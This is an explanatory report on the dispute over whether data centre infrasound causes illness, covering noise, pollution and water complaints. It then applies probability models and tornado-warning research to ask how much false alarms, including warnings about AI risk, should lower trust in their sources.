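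Masley tells readers they don't need to trust him, only the researchers whose studies Jordan cites, and a later version of his post has a section for their responses. As of 29 April, it contained one reply, from Swen Müller, who had written a rebuttal of a heart muscle study Jordan cited. Masley acknowledges that this is not as good as hearing from the cited researchers themselves. His reading of the papers is mostly persuasive because their methods and conclusions are public, but no researcher whose study appears in the video had endorsed it.

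Masley is less careful about what did make people ill. Cheryl Shadden, who lives across the road from the Granbury mine, told Jordan about dizziness, nausea, ringing ears and permanent "conduction hearing loss". Jordan also heard about a local girl whose seizures stopped after her family moved away. Masley attributes the symptoms around the mine to audible noise and stress, and calls the hearing loss a direct injury from noise. But noise normally damages the inner ear, and conductive hearing loss arises in the outer or middle ear. As with Pierpont's families, the girl's recovery after moving does not show which of many changes mattered.

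Masley also condemns Jordan for letting Shadden believe the interview was only about noise pollution. That may have been unfair to Shadden, but it makes it unlikely that Jordan's theory of infrasound shaped her answers.

### Jordan's response

Jordan conceded that his on-screen graphics "are not always citations, but sometimes may appear to be". Viewers cannot tell which are which. He stood by his conclusions and objected to the word "fake" because a harm that nobody has demonstrated may still exist. Masley accepts that such harms could exist, but thinks half a century of research would have found them. This disagreement is partly about what "fake" means. The sham-controlled trials make illness from inaudible infrasound unlikely, but they do not rule out every rare or slow effect.

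Jordan suggested a possible mechanism, citing research on proteins in cell membranes that respond to pressure. Masley replied that the review he linked to found minimal physiological changes in short human studies at moderate intensities.

Jordan's second post, *infragate pt2*, defends a small 2026 study of infrasound and the stress hormone cortisol. Critics had added up the raw data and found that cortisol changes were more favourable with infrasound than without it. Jordan agrees with the arithmetic but attributes the result to large spikes in a few people who were not exposed to infrasound. By his account, the researchers' unadjusted analysis showed no main effect of infrasound, and an effect appeared only after they adjusted for how irritated, afraid or upset participants said they felt.

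That adjustment can produce an effect that isn't there if infrasound, or anything people noticed about it, affected their feelings, because comparing only people with similar feelings then makes the comparison between the two conditions unfair. Jordan also stresses that cortisol rose in the infrasound group, but he says it generally rose during the sessions anyway. The study is a reason to run a larger one, and Jordan says nobody involved expected it to be the final word.

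Much of Jordan's reply is about money, and it presents Masley's rebuttal as paid work on behalf of data centres. Masley had recently received a grant from Coefficient Giving, a funder associated with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement many of whose members worry about risks from advanced AI. Masley says that nobody told him to write the rebuttal, and that the donors he is associated with mostly oppose rapid AI progress. It is fair for readers to know about the grant and about Jordan's income from his videos, but neither affects what the cited papers found. Readers who decide that Masley is a shill might also discount warnings about AI from the same movement, though nobody seems to have measured whether they do.

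### Joshi's criticism of both

In *The exact wrong lesson to learn from data centre infrasound fears*, Joshi finds no errors in Masley's references and agrees that Jordan should have run his test with much tighter controls, ideally with scientists. He thinks Jordan means well but may do harm, because a vivid warning of illness can help cause it, especially among people already under stress.

The Auckland experiments make it plausible that Jordan's video causes symptoms, but nobody has tested this. The residents he filmed in Granbury had complained before the video existed, so it cannot have caused their original symptoms. Any effect would appear in people who live near a data centre and felt well until they watched the video. Researchers could test for this by surveying the health of people near a data centre before and after they see a similar film.

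Joshi criticises Masley for saying little about developers' conduct in his rebuttal, and fears that this omission will help technology companies treat every objection as a delusion. In Joshi's experience, campaigners against wind farms succeeded where developers had already angered the neighbours, and sharing the income did more good than debunking. Field evidence from wind farms supports his explanation better for opposition than for symptoms.

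The criticism is also partly about proportion. Masley describes serious misconduct at Colossus and calls the noise in Granbury a disaster, and Joshi acknowledges that Masley mentions some bad projects. Joshi is hostile to the whole AI industry. He doubts that benefit sharing would rescue data centres, because companies are building too many too fast, so he may not think the industry can apply the lesson he prefers to draw from wind power.

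### Which complaints hold up

The case against inaudible infrasound causing illness rests mainly on research into wind turbines. Jordan answers that data centres sound very different. Turbine infrasound comes from slowly rotating blades and depends on the wind, whereas data centres have fast fans running day and night, and many also have large diesel generators. Data centres are also often closer to homes. These differences affect how much infrasound reaches a bedroom and at which frequencies, but they are no reason to expect the body to respond differently to the same pressure at the same frequency.

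Masley puts infrasound at homes near both data centres and turbines at about 50 to 75 dB(G), at least 20 decibels below the threshold of hearing, but he cites no data centre measurements with this figure. Independent, calibrated readings near data centres would be more useful than further argument about turbine studies. If the readings were much higher than Masley's figure, a blind trial with recorded data centre sound would be worthwhile. Masley suggests looking at data centre workers, who have the greatest exposure. That would be a helpful check, though workers who felt ill might have left.

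The evidence is much better for audible noise, and Jordan, Masley and Joshi all consider the problem real. Masley cites a Virginia report that put data centre noise at 40 to 59 decibels. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has an outdoor guideline of 55 decibels, and turbine noise annoys some people above 40, so complaints are to be expected at the upper end of the Virginia range. The Granbury mine is far louder, at a reported 70 to 90 decibels.

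The BL:UF's *The Noise Coming Off Data Centers Might Be Making Neighbors Sick* argues that a data centre can meet legal noise limits while sending low-frequency sound into homes. This is a valid criticism of A-weighted limits, which heavily discount a deep hum that people can hear. However, the article does not distinguish the hum from infrasound when it calls their role in causing the symptoms an open question, and that question is considerably more open for the hum than for infrasound.

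Air pollution is the most serious of the four complaints. According to Masley, Colossus ran up to 35 gas turbines without permits for about a year in a neighbourhood whose air was already heavily polluted. Most data centres draw power from the grid, so much of their pollution comes from distant power stations. Environmental Protection Network's *The Hidden Health Costs of AI Data Centers* (2026) cites an estimate that air pollution related to data centres could cost the American public 11.7 to 20.9 billion dollars a year in health damage by 2028. In the high-growth scenario, it could contribute to about 1,300 premature deaths and 600,000 cases of asthma symptoms.

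These figures are projections publicised by an advocacy group. But decades of research link pollution from burning fuel to heart and lung disease, and the uncertainty is mostly about how much fuel data centres will burn and who will breathe the fumes. Local evidence is thinner, and HEI Energy, a research programme of the Health Effects Institute, is still planning its work on emissions and noise from on-site power sources.

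**Water.** *Data Centers Are Fine, Actually* (Bateman and Masley, 2026), an episode of the Carnegie podcast *The World Unpacked*, discusses Masley's case that data centres are not especially heavy users of resources. He rejects, for instance, the idea that each question to a chatbot uses a bottle of water. Public health experts interviewed by *The Nation's Health* still list heavy water use among their concerns. Both positions can be right, because an industry may use little of a country's water and still strain one town's supply.

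Masley argues that the Memphis area is not short of water and that xAI has not caused water bills to rise. The first point is relevant, but the second is weaker because water prices are often a poor measure of scarcity. Joshi complains that OpenAI discloses no figures for its water use and that Anthropic cites Masley's posts instead of publishing its own figures. Outsiders cannot settle the local disputes without figures for each site.

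### How the warning spread

Other writers soon repeated Jordan's warning, often with fewer qualifications. On 17 May the blogger buddyhuggins summarised the video in a post with the same title, *Datacenters Behaving Like Acoustic Weapons* (2026). Twelve days later, EPA Watch, which is not a government site, published *AI data centers’ “infrasound” pollution linked to nausea, insomnia in nearby residents* (2026). The article reports residents' own explanations of their symptoms and then describes the effects of infrasound "at high volumes", but it does not establish that the residents were exposed to anything near those volumes.

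In *The Hum Nobody's Studying*, the newsletter writer targetedtactics presents vibroacoustic disease as "a documented clinical syndrome" and describes its effects as "abnormal growth of extracellular matrices", the phrase Jordan had used in the video. The writer may have taken the phrase from him or from a shared source, but Jordan had said only that the disease "suggests" such growth.

Jordan says people also cite his work at local government meetings on zoning and data centre moratoriums, and Masley does not dispute this. Joshi, however, found few formal objections based on infrasound and thought most of the talk was on social media. Both accounts could be true if speakers raise infrasound at meetings but campaign groups leave it out of their written objections. Joshi also reports that Robert Bryce, a long-standing opponent of wind power, has taken up the subject, and that groups opposed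 to wind farms have celebrated new rules on low-frequency noise from data centres.

Some local governments have tried to distinguish between the claims. The City of Linn Valley's *Data Center Noise and Infrasound* tells residents that some concerns on social media are legitimate, but that several popular claims go beyond the research. It lists the likely sources of noise, from cooling fans to on-site gas turbines, so residents can ask a developer specific questions. Rules on low-frequency noise could do some good if they cover the hum people can hear, even if the fear of infrasound that prompted them is mistaken.

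### What Kennedy has said and ordered

Joshi writes that the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., ordered an investigation into wind farm infrasound and "is doing the same for data centres". News reports do not confirm this. Bloomberg Government's *RFK Jr. Orders CDC Study on Alleged Harms of Offshore Wind Farms* (2025) describes an instruction to prepare research on offshore wind farms and their impact on fishing businesses. A longer extract quoted by Gizmodo lists electromagnetic fields from undersea cables among the effects under investigation. Kennedy's department told The Hill that the government shutdown had halted the work.

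Kennedy has criticised data centres over their effect on farmland. In June 2026 he told a Michigan outlet that the priority had to be producing food and that "we're seeing threats from data centers" (Borst, 2026, *RFK Jr. condemns data center 'threats' to farms*). In September he asked the public for input on health research into electromagnetic fields and wireless radiation (Etzel, 2026, *RFK Jr. takes step toward renewed electromagnetic radiation rules*). Neither the remark nor the request concerns infrasound, and Joshi's statement about data centres remains unconfirmed.

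Activists in Kennedy's "Make America Healthy Again" movement have campaigned on a much better-supported harm, the pollution from coal power for data centres. In August nearly 200 of them wrote to President Trump to oppose this use of coal (Swenson, 2026, *MAHA activists urge Trump against promoting coal*). They asked for "health-first standards for AI infrastructure" (Axios, 2026, *MAHA warns Trump against coal-powered data centers*). In September former EPA officials also warned about pollution from powering data centres (Gopal, 2026, *Data Center Boom Brings Health Hazards, Former EPA Officials Warn*).

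### Has the weak claim discredited the strong ones?

Joshi expects technology executives to cite infrasound to dismiss complaints about noise and pollution. His main evidence is the precedent of Masley calling worries about water "fake", an argument that Joshi says OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later used. He also quotes a social media post by someone losing patience with "data centers gave me lyme disease" stories. In neither case did anyone cite infrasound to reject a complaint about air pollution.

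People who want to dismiss the opposition to data centres evidently have arguments other than infrasound. The White House response to the coal letter is a small example. A spokesperson had reason to make the activists look foolish and could have associated them with infrasound. According to Swenson, she instead pointed to lower greenhouse gas emissions during Trump's first term and attacked "radical climate policies". Other defenders of data centres have blamed foreign influence. *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers* describes a report from the Bitcoin Policy Institute, which House Republicans also cited, alleging that a network of nonprofit funding connects the opposition to the Chinese Communist Party.

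Masley also worries that residents who blame infrasound for harm from audible noise may spend their money and their time at hearings on a claim they are likely to lose. This is a reasonable concern in Granbury, where the noise alone would justify action, but he gives no example of a case that failed for this reason.

The only evidence so far that the infrasound claim has discredited stronger complaints is a prediction and an analogy. Researchers could test the idea better by using records of planning meetings to compare how officials answered complaints about noise and pollution in places where speakers had also raised infrasound and in similar places where they had not. They would need to account for the fact that people may turn to infrasound after officials have already dismissed their other complaints.

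## How much a false alarm should lower trust, in numbers

Surveys show that many people distrust AI scientists, but they do not measure how much distrust earlier false alarms would justify. By the standard of probability theory, a source should lose little trust each time a disaster it called unlikely fails to happen, but a great deal if it had been nearly certain of the disaster.

### When a warning is worth giving

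In Aesop's fable, a shepherd boy cries wolf several times when there is none, and the villagers ignore him when a wolf comes. The usual moral is about lying. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, asked when an honest boy should call. They used the cost-loss model, with which meteorologists work out the value of a forecast. Turning out costs the villagers C whether or not there is a wolf, and ignoring a real wolf costs them L. If the probability of a wolf is p, staying at home costs pL on average, so the boy should call when:

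p × L > C, or p > C / L

Roulston and Smith priced the response at six villagers for an hour at 10 dollars each, and the loss at three sheep worth 200 dollars each. The ratio of cost to loss (C / L) is then 60 / 600, so the boy should call whenever he thinks a wolf is more than 10 per cent likely. The villagers in the fable stopped responding after two or three false alarms, but if all the boy's calls were only just above that threshold, almost nine in ten would be false alarms and the village would still be slightly better off answering every call.

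This assumes that turning out prevents the whole loss. If the villagers could save only half the sheep, the threshold would double to 20 per cent. People disagree about how large the downsides of a response such as pausing AI development would be and how much danger it would remove. Two people who agree on the probability of harm can therefore disagree about whether it justifies acting.

Some people who worry about AI use the same arithmetic to defend frequent warnings. If losing the flock is a hundred times as bad as turning out for nothing, the threshold is 1 per cent, and up to 99 false alarms are worth putting up with for each real wolf. A good reply is that the neighbours may have less to lose than the shepherd. Suppose a wolf is only ten times as bad for them as a wasted trip, and a warning has a 5 per cent chance of being right. Counted in wasted trips, the expected gain from responding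 is:

for the shepherd: 0.05 × 100 − 1 = 4

for a neighbour: 0.05 × 10 − 1 = −0.5

Even neighbours who trust the shepherd completely can be right to stay in bed when he is right to call, so a weak response to a warning doesn't prove that people disbelieve it. The shepherd would do better to say how likely he thinks the wolf is, so that each neighbour can apply their own threshold for getting up. Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, found some support for this in a laboratory game. When protection was expensive, players took it in 88 per cent of the rounds that called for it if they saw the probability of a loss, but in 62 per cent if they received only advice.

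A forecaster might also hold back weaker warnings because listeners tire of false alarms. Roulston and Smith added a compliance rate to their model, the share of people who act on a warning, and let it rise with the forecaster's threshold, the probability above which the forecaster warns. In the simplest version the two are equal, so a forecaster who warns only above 60 per cent gets 60 per cent of people to act. If protection is very cheap and all forecast probabilities are equally common, the best threshold is 1/√3, or about 58 per cent. With more patient listeners and a cost-loss ratio of 1 per cent, the best threshold is about 30 per cent, and using it cuts the expected cost by more than half compared with warning at 1 per cent.

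This is only a weak case for keeping quiet about AI until the danger is nearly certain. Roulston and Smith chose their compliance curve for simplicity, and they acknowledge that the real one is poorly understood. The benefit of holding back also falls below 5 per cent when high probabilities are rare and listeners are very intolerant of false alarms, because such listeners act only on near-certain forecasts, which hardly ever come.

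### What a false alarm reveals about its source

Suppose a listener does not know whether a source is careful or careless, and gives each even odds. One in 20 of a careful source's warnings comes true, compared with one in 200 of a careless source's. Both are wrong nearly all the time, so a single false alarm does little to tell them apart. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives:

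P(careful, after one false alarm) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.995) ≈ 0.49

For twenty false alarms in a row, the listener raises 0.95 and 0.995 to the twentieth power. Now suppose instead that a careful source claims 90 per cent certainty and is right that often, while a careless source is still right only once in 200 times. The results are:

| What the listener has seen | Chance of this from a careful source | Chance from a careless source | Probability that the source is careful |
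|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | – | 50% |
| One false alarm | 0.950 | 0.995 | 49% |
| Twenty false alarms | 0.358 | 0.905 | 28% |
| One miss after claiming 90% certainty | 0.100 | 0.995 | 9% |

One false alarm lowers trust in the modest source by 1 point and in the confident source by 41, because the loss depends on how much confidence the source stated. Twenty false alarms in a row lower trust in the modest source less than one might expect, because even a careful source has a 36 per cent chance of such a run.

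In this example, a correct warning should change trust much more than a false alarm. A careful source is ten times as likely as a careless one to give a warning that comes true, so one correct warning raises trust from 50 to 91 per cent, and it takes about 50 false alarms to cancel that gain. Slovic found that bad news about a nuclear plant changes trust more than good news does, but the reverse is reasonable for someone who warns of rare events. People who warn of human extinction can't gain trust this way, because nobody would be left to credit them if they were right.

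The listener also has to decide whether to act on the next warning. At first, the chance that a warning is true is the average of 5 and 0.5 per cent, or 2.75 per cent. After twenty false alarms it is:

0.28 × 0.05 + 0.72 × 0.005 ≈ 0.018, or 1.8 per cent

The shepherd, whose threshold is 1 per cent, should still respond to the twenty-first warning and should stop only after 45 false alarms in a row. A neighbour with a threshold of 10 per cent should not have responded to the first warning.

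Real listeners seldom know any of these figures. They have to guess how often a careful source would be right, and they may suspect that the source is lying, a possibility the example leaves out. The example also assumes that the response did not prevent the harm. If the villagers' shouting scares wolves away, finding no wolf is much weaker evidence against the boy.

### When one source's failures count against another

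A source can lose trust because of somebody else's false alarms. Suppose the listener starts with even odds on each of two sources, and gives a 50 per cent chance that they share the same reliability, perhaps because they use the same methods. The first source then gives twenty false alarms. If the two share their reliability, trust in the second should also fall to 28 per cent. If they do not, it should stay at 50. The listener averages the two possibilities:

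P(second source is careful) = 0.5 × 0.28 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.39

The second source has lost 11 points without giving any warnings. It would have lost about 2 if the listener had put the chance of shared reliability at 10 per cent.

How much one source's false alarm should lower trust in another therefore depends on what the two have in common. A listener learns almost nothing about how AI researchers work from Pierpont's telephone interviews, so trust in those researchers should hardly change if her claim fails. Two AI organisations that rely on the same argument have much more in common, so if that argument fails, trust in both should fall.

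Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020), in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, tested whether people reason along these lines. They used a model by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, in which a reliable source reports the truth and an unreliable one answers at random. In the first of two online experiments, 100 people put the chance of a British stock market crash within six months at 32 per cent on average, and the reliability of economists at 60 per cent. Three economists then said, one after another, that they were certain it would crash.

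With those starting values, the model's estimate of the first economist's reliability drops from 60 to 49 per cent after the surprising prediction, then rises to 66 per cent when one independent colleague agrees and 73 per cent when a second does. Participants' ratings also fell and then rose. Their trust fell again when they learned that all three economists had attended the same school and followed the same theories, especially if the school had a bad reputation. In a second experiment, another 100 people were not told whether the school was good or bad, and they too revised their trust broadly as the model predicts.

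The experiments suggest that people understand why a shared background matters. They do not measure how much trust people lose after a real failure, because these participants never found out whether the market crashed.

Agreement among people with a shared background is also weaker evidence. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) sets out a model for intelligence analysts that treats dependent sources as a single source and revises its credibility after each report. If a hundred AI researchers who learned from one another sign a warning, their signatures are weaker evidence than a hundred independent opinions. Critics should apply the same assumption when a signatory is wrong. If they dismiss the signatures as the view of one closed circle, they may count one member's mistake against the rest, but they have much less reason to if they treat the signatories as independent.

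Listeners often judge a group because they cannot keep track of its members. Tirole (1993) notes in *A Theory of Collective Reputations* that a group's reputation would not matter if everyone could see each individual's record perfectly. In his model of corruption, newcomers suffer for what their elders did. Since people distrust them anyway, they gain little from staying honest, and the bad reputation can outlast everyone who earned it. Forecasting is different from corruption, but a young researcher whom the public confuses with earlier alarmists may also gain little from being careful. Public records for individual forecasters would help by letting listeners judge each person instead of the group.

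A warning can also lower trust in its source before anyone knows whether it is false. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments in which people trusted a source less after it made an unexpected claim, such as that Valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough. For the same reason, people who think extinction from AI is very unlikely may distrust anyone who predicts it, even without having heard any earlier false alarms.

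Collins and colleagues describe a second model, in which a source's claim can count as evidence against what it says. If a used-car dealer recommends one of two cars, a wary buyer might prefer the other. A listener who saw AI researchers this way would become less worried each time they gave a warning, and two groups who saw each other this way would move further apart in their views the more they talked.

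### Repeated cautions

In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, the blogger Scott Alexander defends people who keep giving the same warning. He imagines a doctor whose patient wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor warns that 100 milligrams may be unsafe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The same happens at 250 milligrams and again at 500. The patient decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 milligrams and dies. The doctor had said each time that the dose might be dangerous, and the patient's surviving the earlier doses does not refute that.

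Alexander's numerical example concerns Western weapons for Ukraine. Suppose one theory gives each new type of weapon a 2 per cent chance of provoking Russia to use a nuclear weapon, and a rival theory gives it no chance. After three new weapons and no nuclear attack, a listener who began with even odds should put the first theory at:

0.98³ / (0.98³ + 1) ≈ 0.485, or 48.5 per cent

Alexander thinks people make the same mistake about AI. Opponents of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, argued that safety advocates had worried about each larger generation of models and had been wrong every time. He replies that the risk grows as models become more powerful, just as a drug's risk grows with the dose, so the safety of earlier models does not show that the next one is safe.

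A small extension of the drug example makes his point stronger. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the drug is harmless at any dose, and a 50 per cent chance that it becomes fatal at one of ten increasing doses, each equally likely. The first dose then carries a 5 per cent risk. After five safe doses:

P(the drug is ever fatal) = (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5) ≈ 0.33

P(the sixth dose is fatal) = 0.33 × 1/5 ≈ 0.067

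The patient should now be more confident that the drug is harmless, but also has more reason to heed the sixth warning than the first. So in an argument about AI, someone who says the safe models so far are reassuring and someone who says the next model is the riskiest yet could both be partly right.

Alexander accepts that this defence does not cover every repeated warning. His example is Penny Panic, who says before each election that the Republicans will make themselves dictators if they win. That risk does not rise with each election, so she cannot use a rising risk to defend her warnings. If she puts the chance at 2 per cent, listeners should lose trust in her slowly. If she puts it at 90 per cent, they should lose trust much faster. A listener who initially gives equal weight to her 90 per cent and to their own estimate of almost zero has a combined estimate of 45 per cent, which should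 fall to 0.09 per cent after three Republican terms without a dictatorship.

The main question for AI is whether the risk is rising, and what it is a risk of. Alexander says it would be surprising if AI never became dangerous, and mentions hacking important systems and helping terrorists. That is a good reason to test each new model for such abilities. It is a much weaker reason to expect extinction, because a technology can become dangerous in many ways without becoming likely to kill everyone, and methods of controlling it may also improve. Evidence that the risk of extinction is rising has to come from something other than the repeated warnings.

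### Warnings with no date

A warning that something will happen "eventually" cannot become a false alarm. Suppose a listener gives a 50 per cent chance to a source's claim and 50 per cent to the view that there is no risk, and ten years pass without a catastrophe. If the source had claimed a 20 per cent risk each year, the probability that the claim is right should fall to 10 per cent. If it had claimed 2 per cent a year, the probability should fall to 45 per cent. If it had said only that the catastrophe would come some day, perhaps centuries from now, the probability would barely change. A source that gives no date therefore avoids losing trust when nothing happens, but it also has no way to gain trust before the catastrophe.

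In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* relies on parables and analogies and offers no testable theory. All three critics run an AI company, so they have an interest in the matter. Defenders of such warnings reply that people worried about AI have made plenty of testable predictions, for instance that AI would become generally capable within decades, which many others doubted. But those predictions cannot settle a dispute with someone who expected equally capable AI but no catastrophe. Neither side of that dispute has yet predicted anything that the other rules out, so the sceptics' position is just as hard to test.

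A forecaster's accuracy on other questions is an imperfect guide to their accuracy about an AI catastrophe. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* argues that forecasters become well calibrated by making short-term predictions about events that have happened many times before, and that no comparable set of predictions exists for an AI catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* provides some evidence from a 2022 survey, which asked 169 people, some experts and others "superforecasters" with excellent records, about risks to humanity and nearer events. Once 38 of the 172 questions had answers, people's accuracy on those questions had almost no correlation with how great they thought the long-term risks were.

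So far, neither the worried nor the unworried forecasters have a better record. Both groups underestimated AI. The superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance, and the experts 8.6 per cent, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. Many more of the questions will have answers in 2030. People who warn about AI could make their claims easier to judge by giving dates and probabilities for events they expect well before any catastrophe, and by choosing events their critics think unlikely.

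### How likely extinction must be to come first

People may fully believe a warning and still not give the danger top priority. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked 185 Americans and 143 people in China how likely human extinction was within about a century, and how likely it would have to be to become society's highest priority. The questions covered extinction from any cause, not just AI.

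| Median answer | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of extinction | 5% | 15% |
| Chance needed to make it the top priority | 30% | 40% |
| Share of people whose second figure exceeded their first | 71% | 64% |

If people chose 30 per cent as a cost-loss threshold, they would have to believe that extinction is only about three times as bad as the cost of making its prevention the top priority. Hardly anyone can believe that, so they were probably not doing this calculation. 30 per cent is also not their threshold for acting at all, since the median American thought the world should spend 11 per cent of its income on reducing the risk, and guessed that it spends 2 per cent.

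The answers also depended on which question people were asked. In the same American sample, 63 per cent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority. At least a third of the sample must therefore have agreed even though their own estimate of the risk was below the probability they said was required. When another 251 Americans ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. All the participants came from online panels, so the exact percentages may not hold for either country as a whole.

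Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's priorities in an experiment with 1,000 Americans. They first asked half of them how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million would have to be to become the top priority. This made the scale of extinction more obvious, and the median likelihood at which that half would make extinction the top priority was 9.5 per cent, compared with 20 per cent in the other half. But the two halves gave extinction about the same priority when they weighed it against issues such as healthcare and education.

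In another experiment, with 568 people, some received 10 to 15 minutes of training in multiplying probabilities by consequences. The training did not change their thresholds or priorities, although their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5 per cent, against 12 per cent among the untrained. Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be fairly fixed, or that people may care more about present suffering, which the study did not examine closely. These experiments give little reason to expect that someone who thinks the risk from AI is 5 per cent would succeed in getting past the public's threshold by saying 30 per cent. The larger figure would also lower trust more if the speaker attached a date and nothing happened.

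## What false alarms and discredited claims do to later warnings

People may lose more trust after a false alarm than probability theory would justify, or they may hardly notice it. The cry-wolf effect is the tendency of people to respond less to warnings after earlier false alarms. Severe weather is the best place to study it, because forecasters give the same kind of warning many times and soon learn whether the storm came. The evidence suggests that the effect exists but is usually small, and that people keep poor track of false alarms.

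### Tornado warnings and casualties

The US National Weather Service warns the public when a tornado seems to be forming or is already on the ground. It tracks its mistakes with the false alarm ratio:

false alarm ratio = false alarms / (false alarms + correct warnings)

Nationally the ratio is about 75 per cent, so three in four tornado warnings are false alarms.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) analysed American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. It found that, other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings were false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 per cent and expected injuries by 14 to 32 per cent. Fewer false alarms reduced casualties about as much as earlier warnings did. Simmons and Sutter therefore doubted that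 the National Weather Service could save lives by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to avoid false alarms.

Casualty figures don't show who heard a warning or how they responded. Some places may have tornadoes that are hard both to forecast and to escape, for instance because they strike at night or behind heavy rain. These places would have more false alarms and more deaths even if nobody there had started ignoring warnings.

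### Who takes shelter

Asking people what they did is a more direct test. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, interviewed 804 people by telephone after 17 severe weather events between 2008 and 2010, in each case within about a month. People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have done anything to protect themselves. For a county whose ratio was ten percentage points higher, the regression implies:

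odds of taking action = e^(−0.020 × 10) ≈ 0.82 times as high, or 18 per cent lower

The odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing were about 39 per cent lower.

Yet these people had little idea how common false alarms were. On a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (all the time), 65 per cent rated their frequency as 1 or 2, although the actual false alarm ratio was over 50 per cent in most of the areas. Their impressions did not predict what they did, either. Perhaps people respond to a rate they cannot put a number on, or perhaps the counties differed in some other way. The 17 events gave at most 17 different county ratios to compare, a much smaller sample than 804. At least two of the events were false alarms, and the researchers included the year of the event when they calculated each county's ratio. A county where no tornado came would therefore tend to have a higher ratio, and its residents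 would also have seen less reason to take shelter. Only 11 per cent of the households sampled took part, and Trainor and colleagues urge "significant caution" about the result.

A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no such effect in four online surveys with more than 4,000 adults in the south-eastern United States. Neither the county's false alarm ratio nor its number of tornado warnings predicted whether people had acted on a warning. Calculations from the published significance levels suggest that a false alarm ratio ten percentage points higher would change the odds of acting by between −3 and +15 per cent in one pair of surveys, and between −6 and +13 per cent in the other. Both ranges exclude the 18 per cent fall found in the telephone study, so lack of precision does not explain the different result.

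The two studies made rather different comparisons. In the south-eastern counties the false-alarm ratio averaged about 87 per cent, and about 30 per cent of respondents lived where every tornado warning in five years had been a false alarm. If people lose patience somewhere between 40 and 70 per cent, comparing high ratios with very high ones would not detect it. The online respondents may also have been recalling tornadoes from long before, whereas the telephone interviewers asked about recent ones. But the online surveys covered many more counties, so a few unusual places are less likely to have produced the result.

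South-eastern residents guessed on average that 39 per cent of warnings were false alarms, less than half the true figure, and their guesses were unrelated to the actual ratio in their county. Those who guessed higher were slightly more likely to have acted on a warning. Lim and colleagues call this counterintuitive and cite a survey by Jauernic and van den Broeke that found the opposite. Perhaps people who took shelter unnecessarily remember false alarms better than people who ignored the siren.

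### Hesitation after a false alarm

Fifty-eight per cent of the south-eastern respondents agreed that a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions. But 44 per cent said they would be more critical of future warnings, and 55 per cent would look for more information before deciding what to do. These answers are compatible, since someone can take a warning seriously and still want to check it first. People mostly expected to feel relief and gratitude if a tornado warning turned out to be false, and they expected no more anger than during the warning itself.

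But some dangers leave very little time for checking. In Carnation, a town below a dam in Washington state, the warning siren has sounded many false alarms. One resident told Nautilus that if it went off now, she would feel a rush of panic but would wait to find out whether the alarm was real. A survey that measured only trust in the siren could miss this delay.

After disasters, people often blame earlier false alarms without measuring their effect. After the deadly floods of July 2025 in Kerr County, Texas, The Independent reported that the local forecasting office had issued more than a dozen flash flood warnings in the previous two months. A water researcher suggested that people who receive several alerts without seeing any danger may assume the alerts are false alarms. That is plausible, but flash floods are also hard to foresee, and we cannot tell from the number of earlier warnings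 how many residents ignored the last one.

### Experiments with false alarms

In an experiment, researchers can choose how many false alarms each person receives, so differences between counties no longer matter. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, asked participants to decide, night after night, whether to salt a town's roads against ice. Salting cost 1,000 dollars of play money, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost 5,000, so it was worth salting whenever the chance of frost was above 20 per cent. A computer gave advice. For some participants it recommended salt at the slightest risk, and for others only when frost was fairly likely. Over 60 nights, 18 of them freezing, the advice performed as follows:

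| Chance of frost needed for the computer to recommend salt | Recommendations | False alarms | Freezing nights missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 |

People made worse decisions when the false alarm rate was very high, as the fable predicts, but also when it was very low. Lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference to how well they decided or how often they followed the advice. The table suggests that this was because reducing false alarms meant missing more freezing nights. When the share of false alarms fell from 64 to 53 per cent, the computer missed 11 freezing nights instead of 2, which gave participants little reason to value its advice. The highest and lowest rates were only 15 points apart, so the experiment could not show how people would treat a source that was nearly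 always right. Adding the probability of frost to the advice helped more than reducing the false alarms did.

Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, studied false alarms and missed alarms separately. They paid British participants to play a ten-round game in which each round was a season. In every round, players received a forecast and said how much of a 500-point budget they would spend on protection against extreme weather. One group received accurate forecasts, and about 28 per cent of its warnings were false alarms by chance. A second group's forecasts often exaggerated the risk, for instance by giving a 60 per cent chance of an extreme season when the true chance was 15 per cent, and about 57 per cent of its warnings were false alarms. A third group's forecasts often understated the risk, so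 it had many extreme seasons without a warning.

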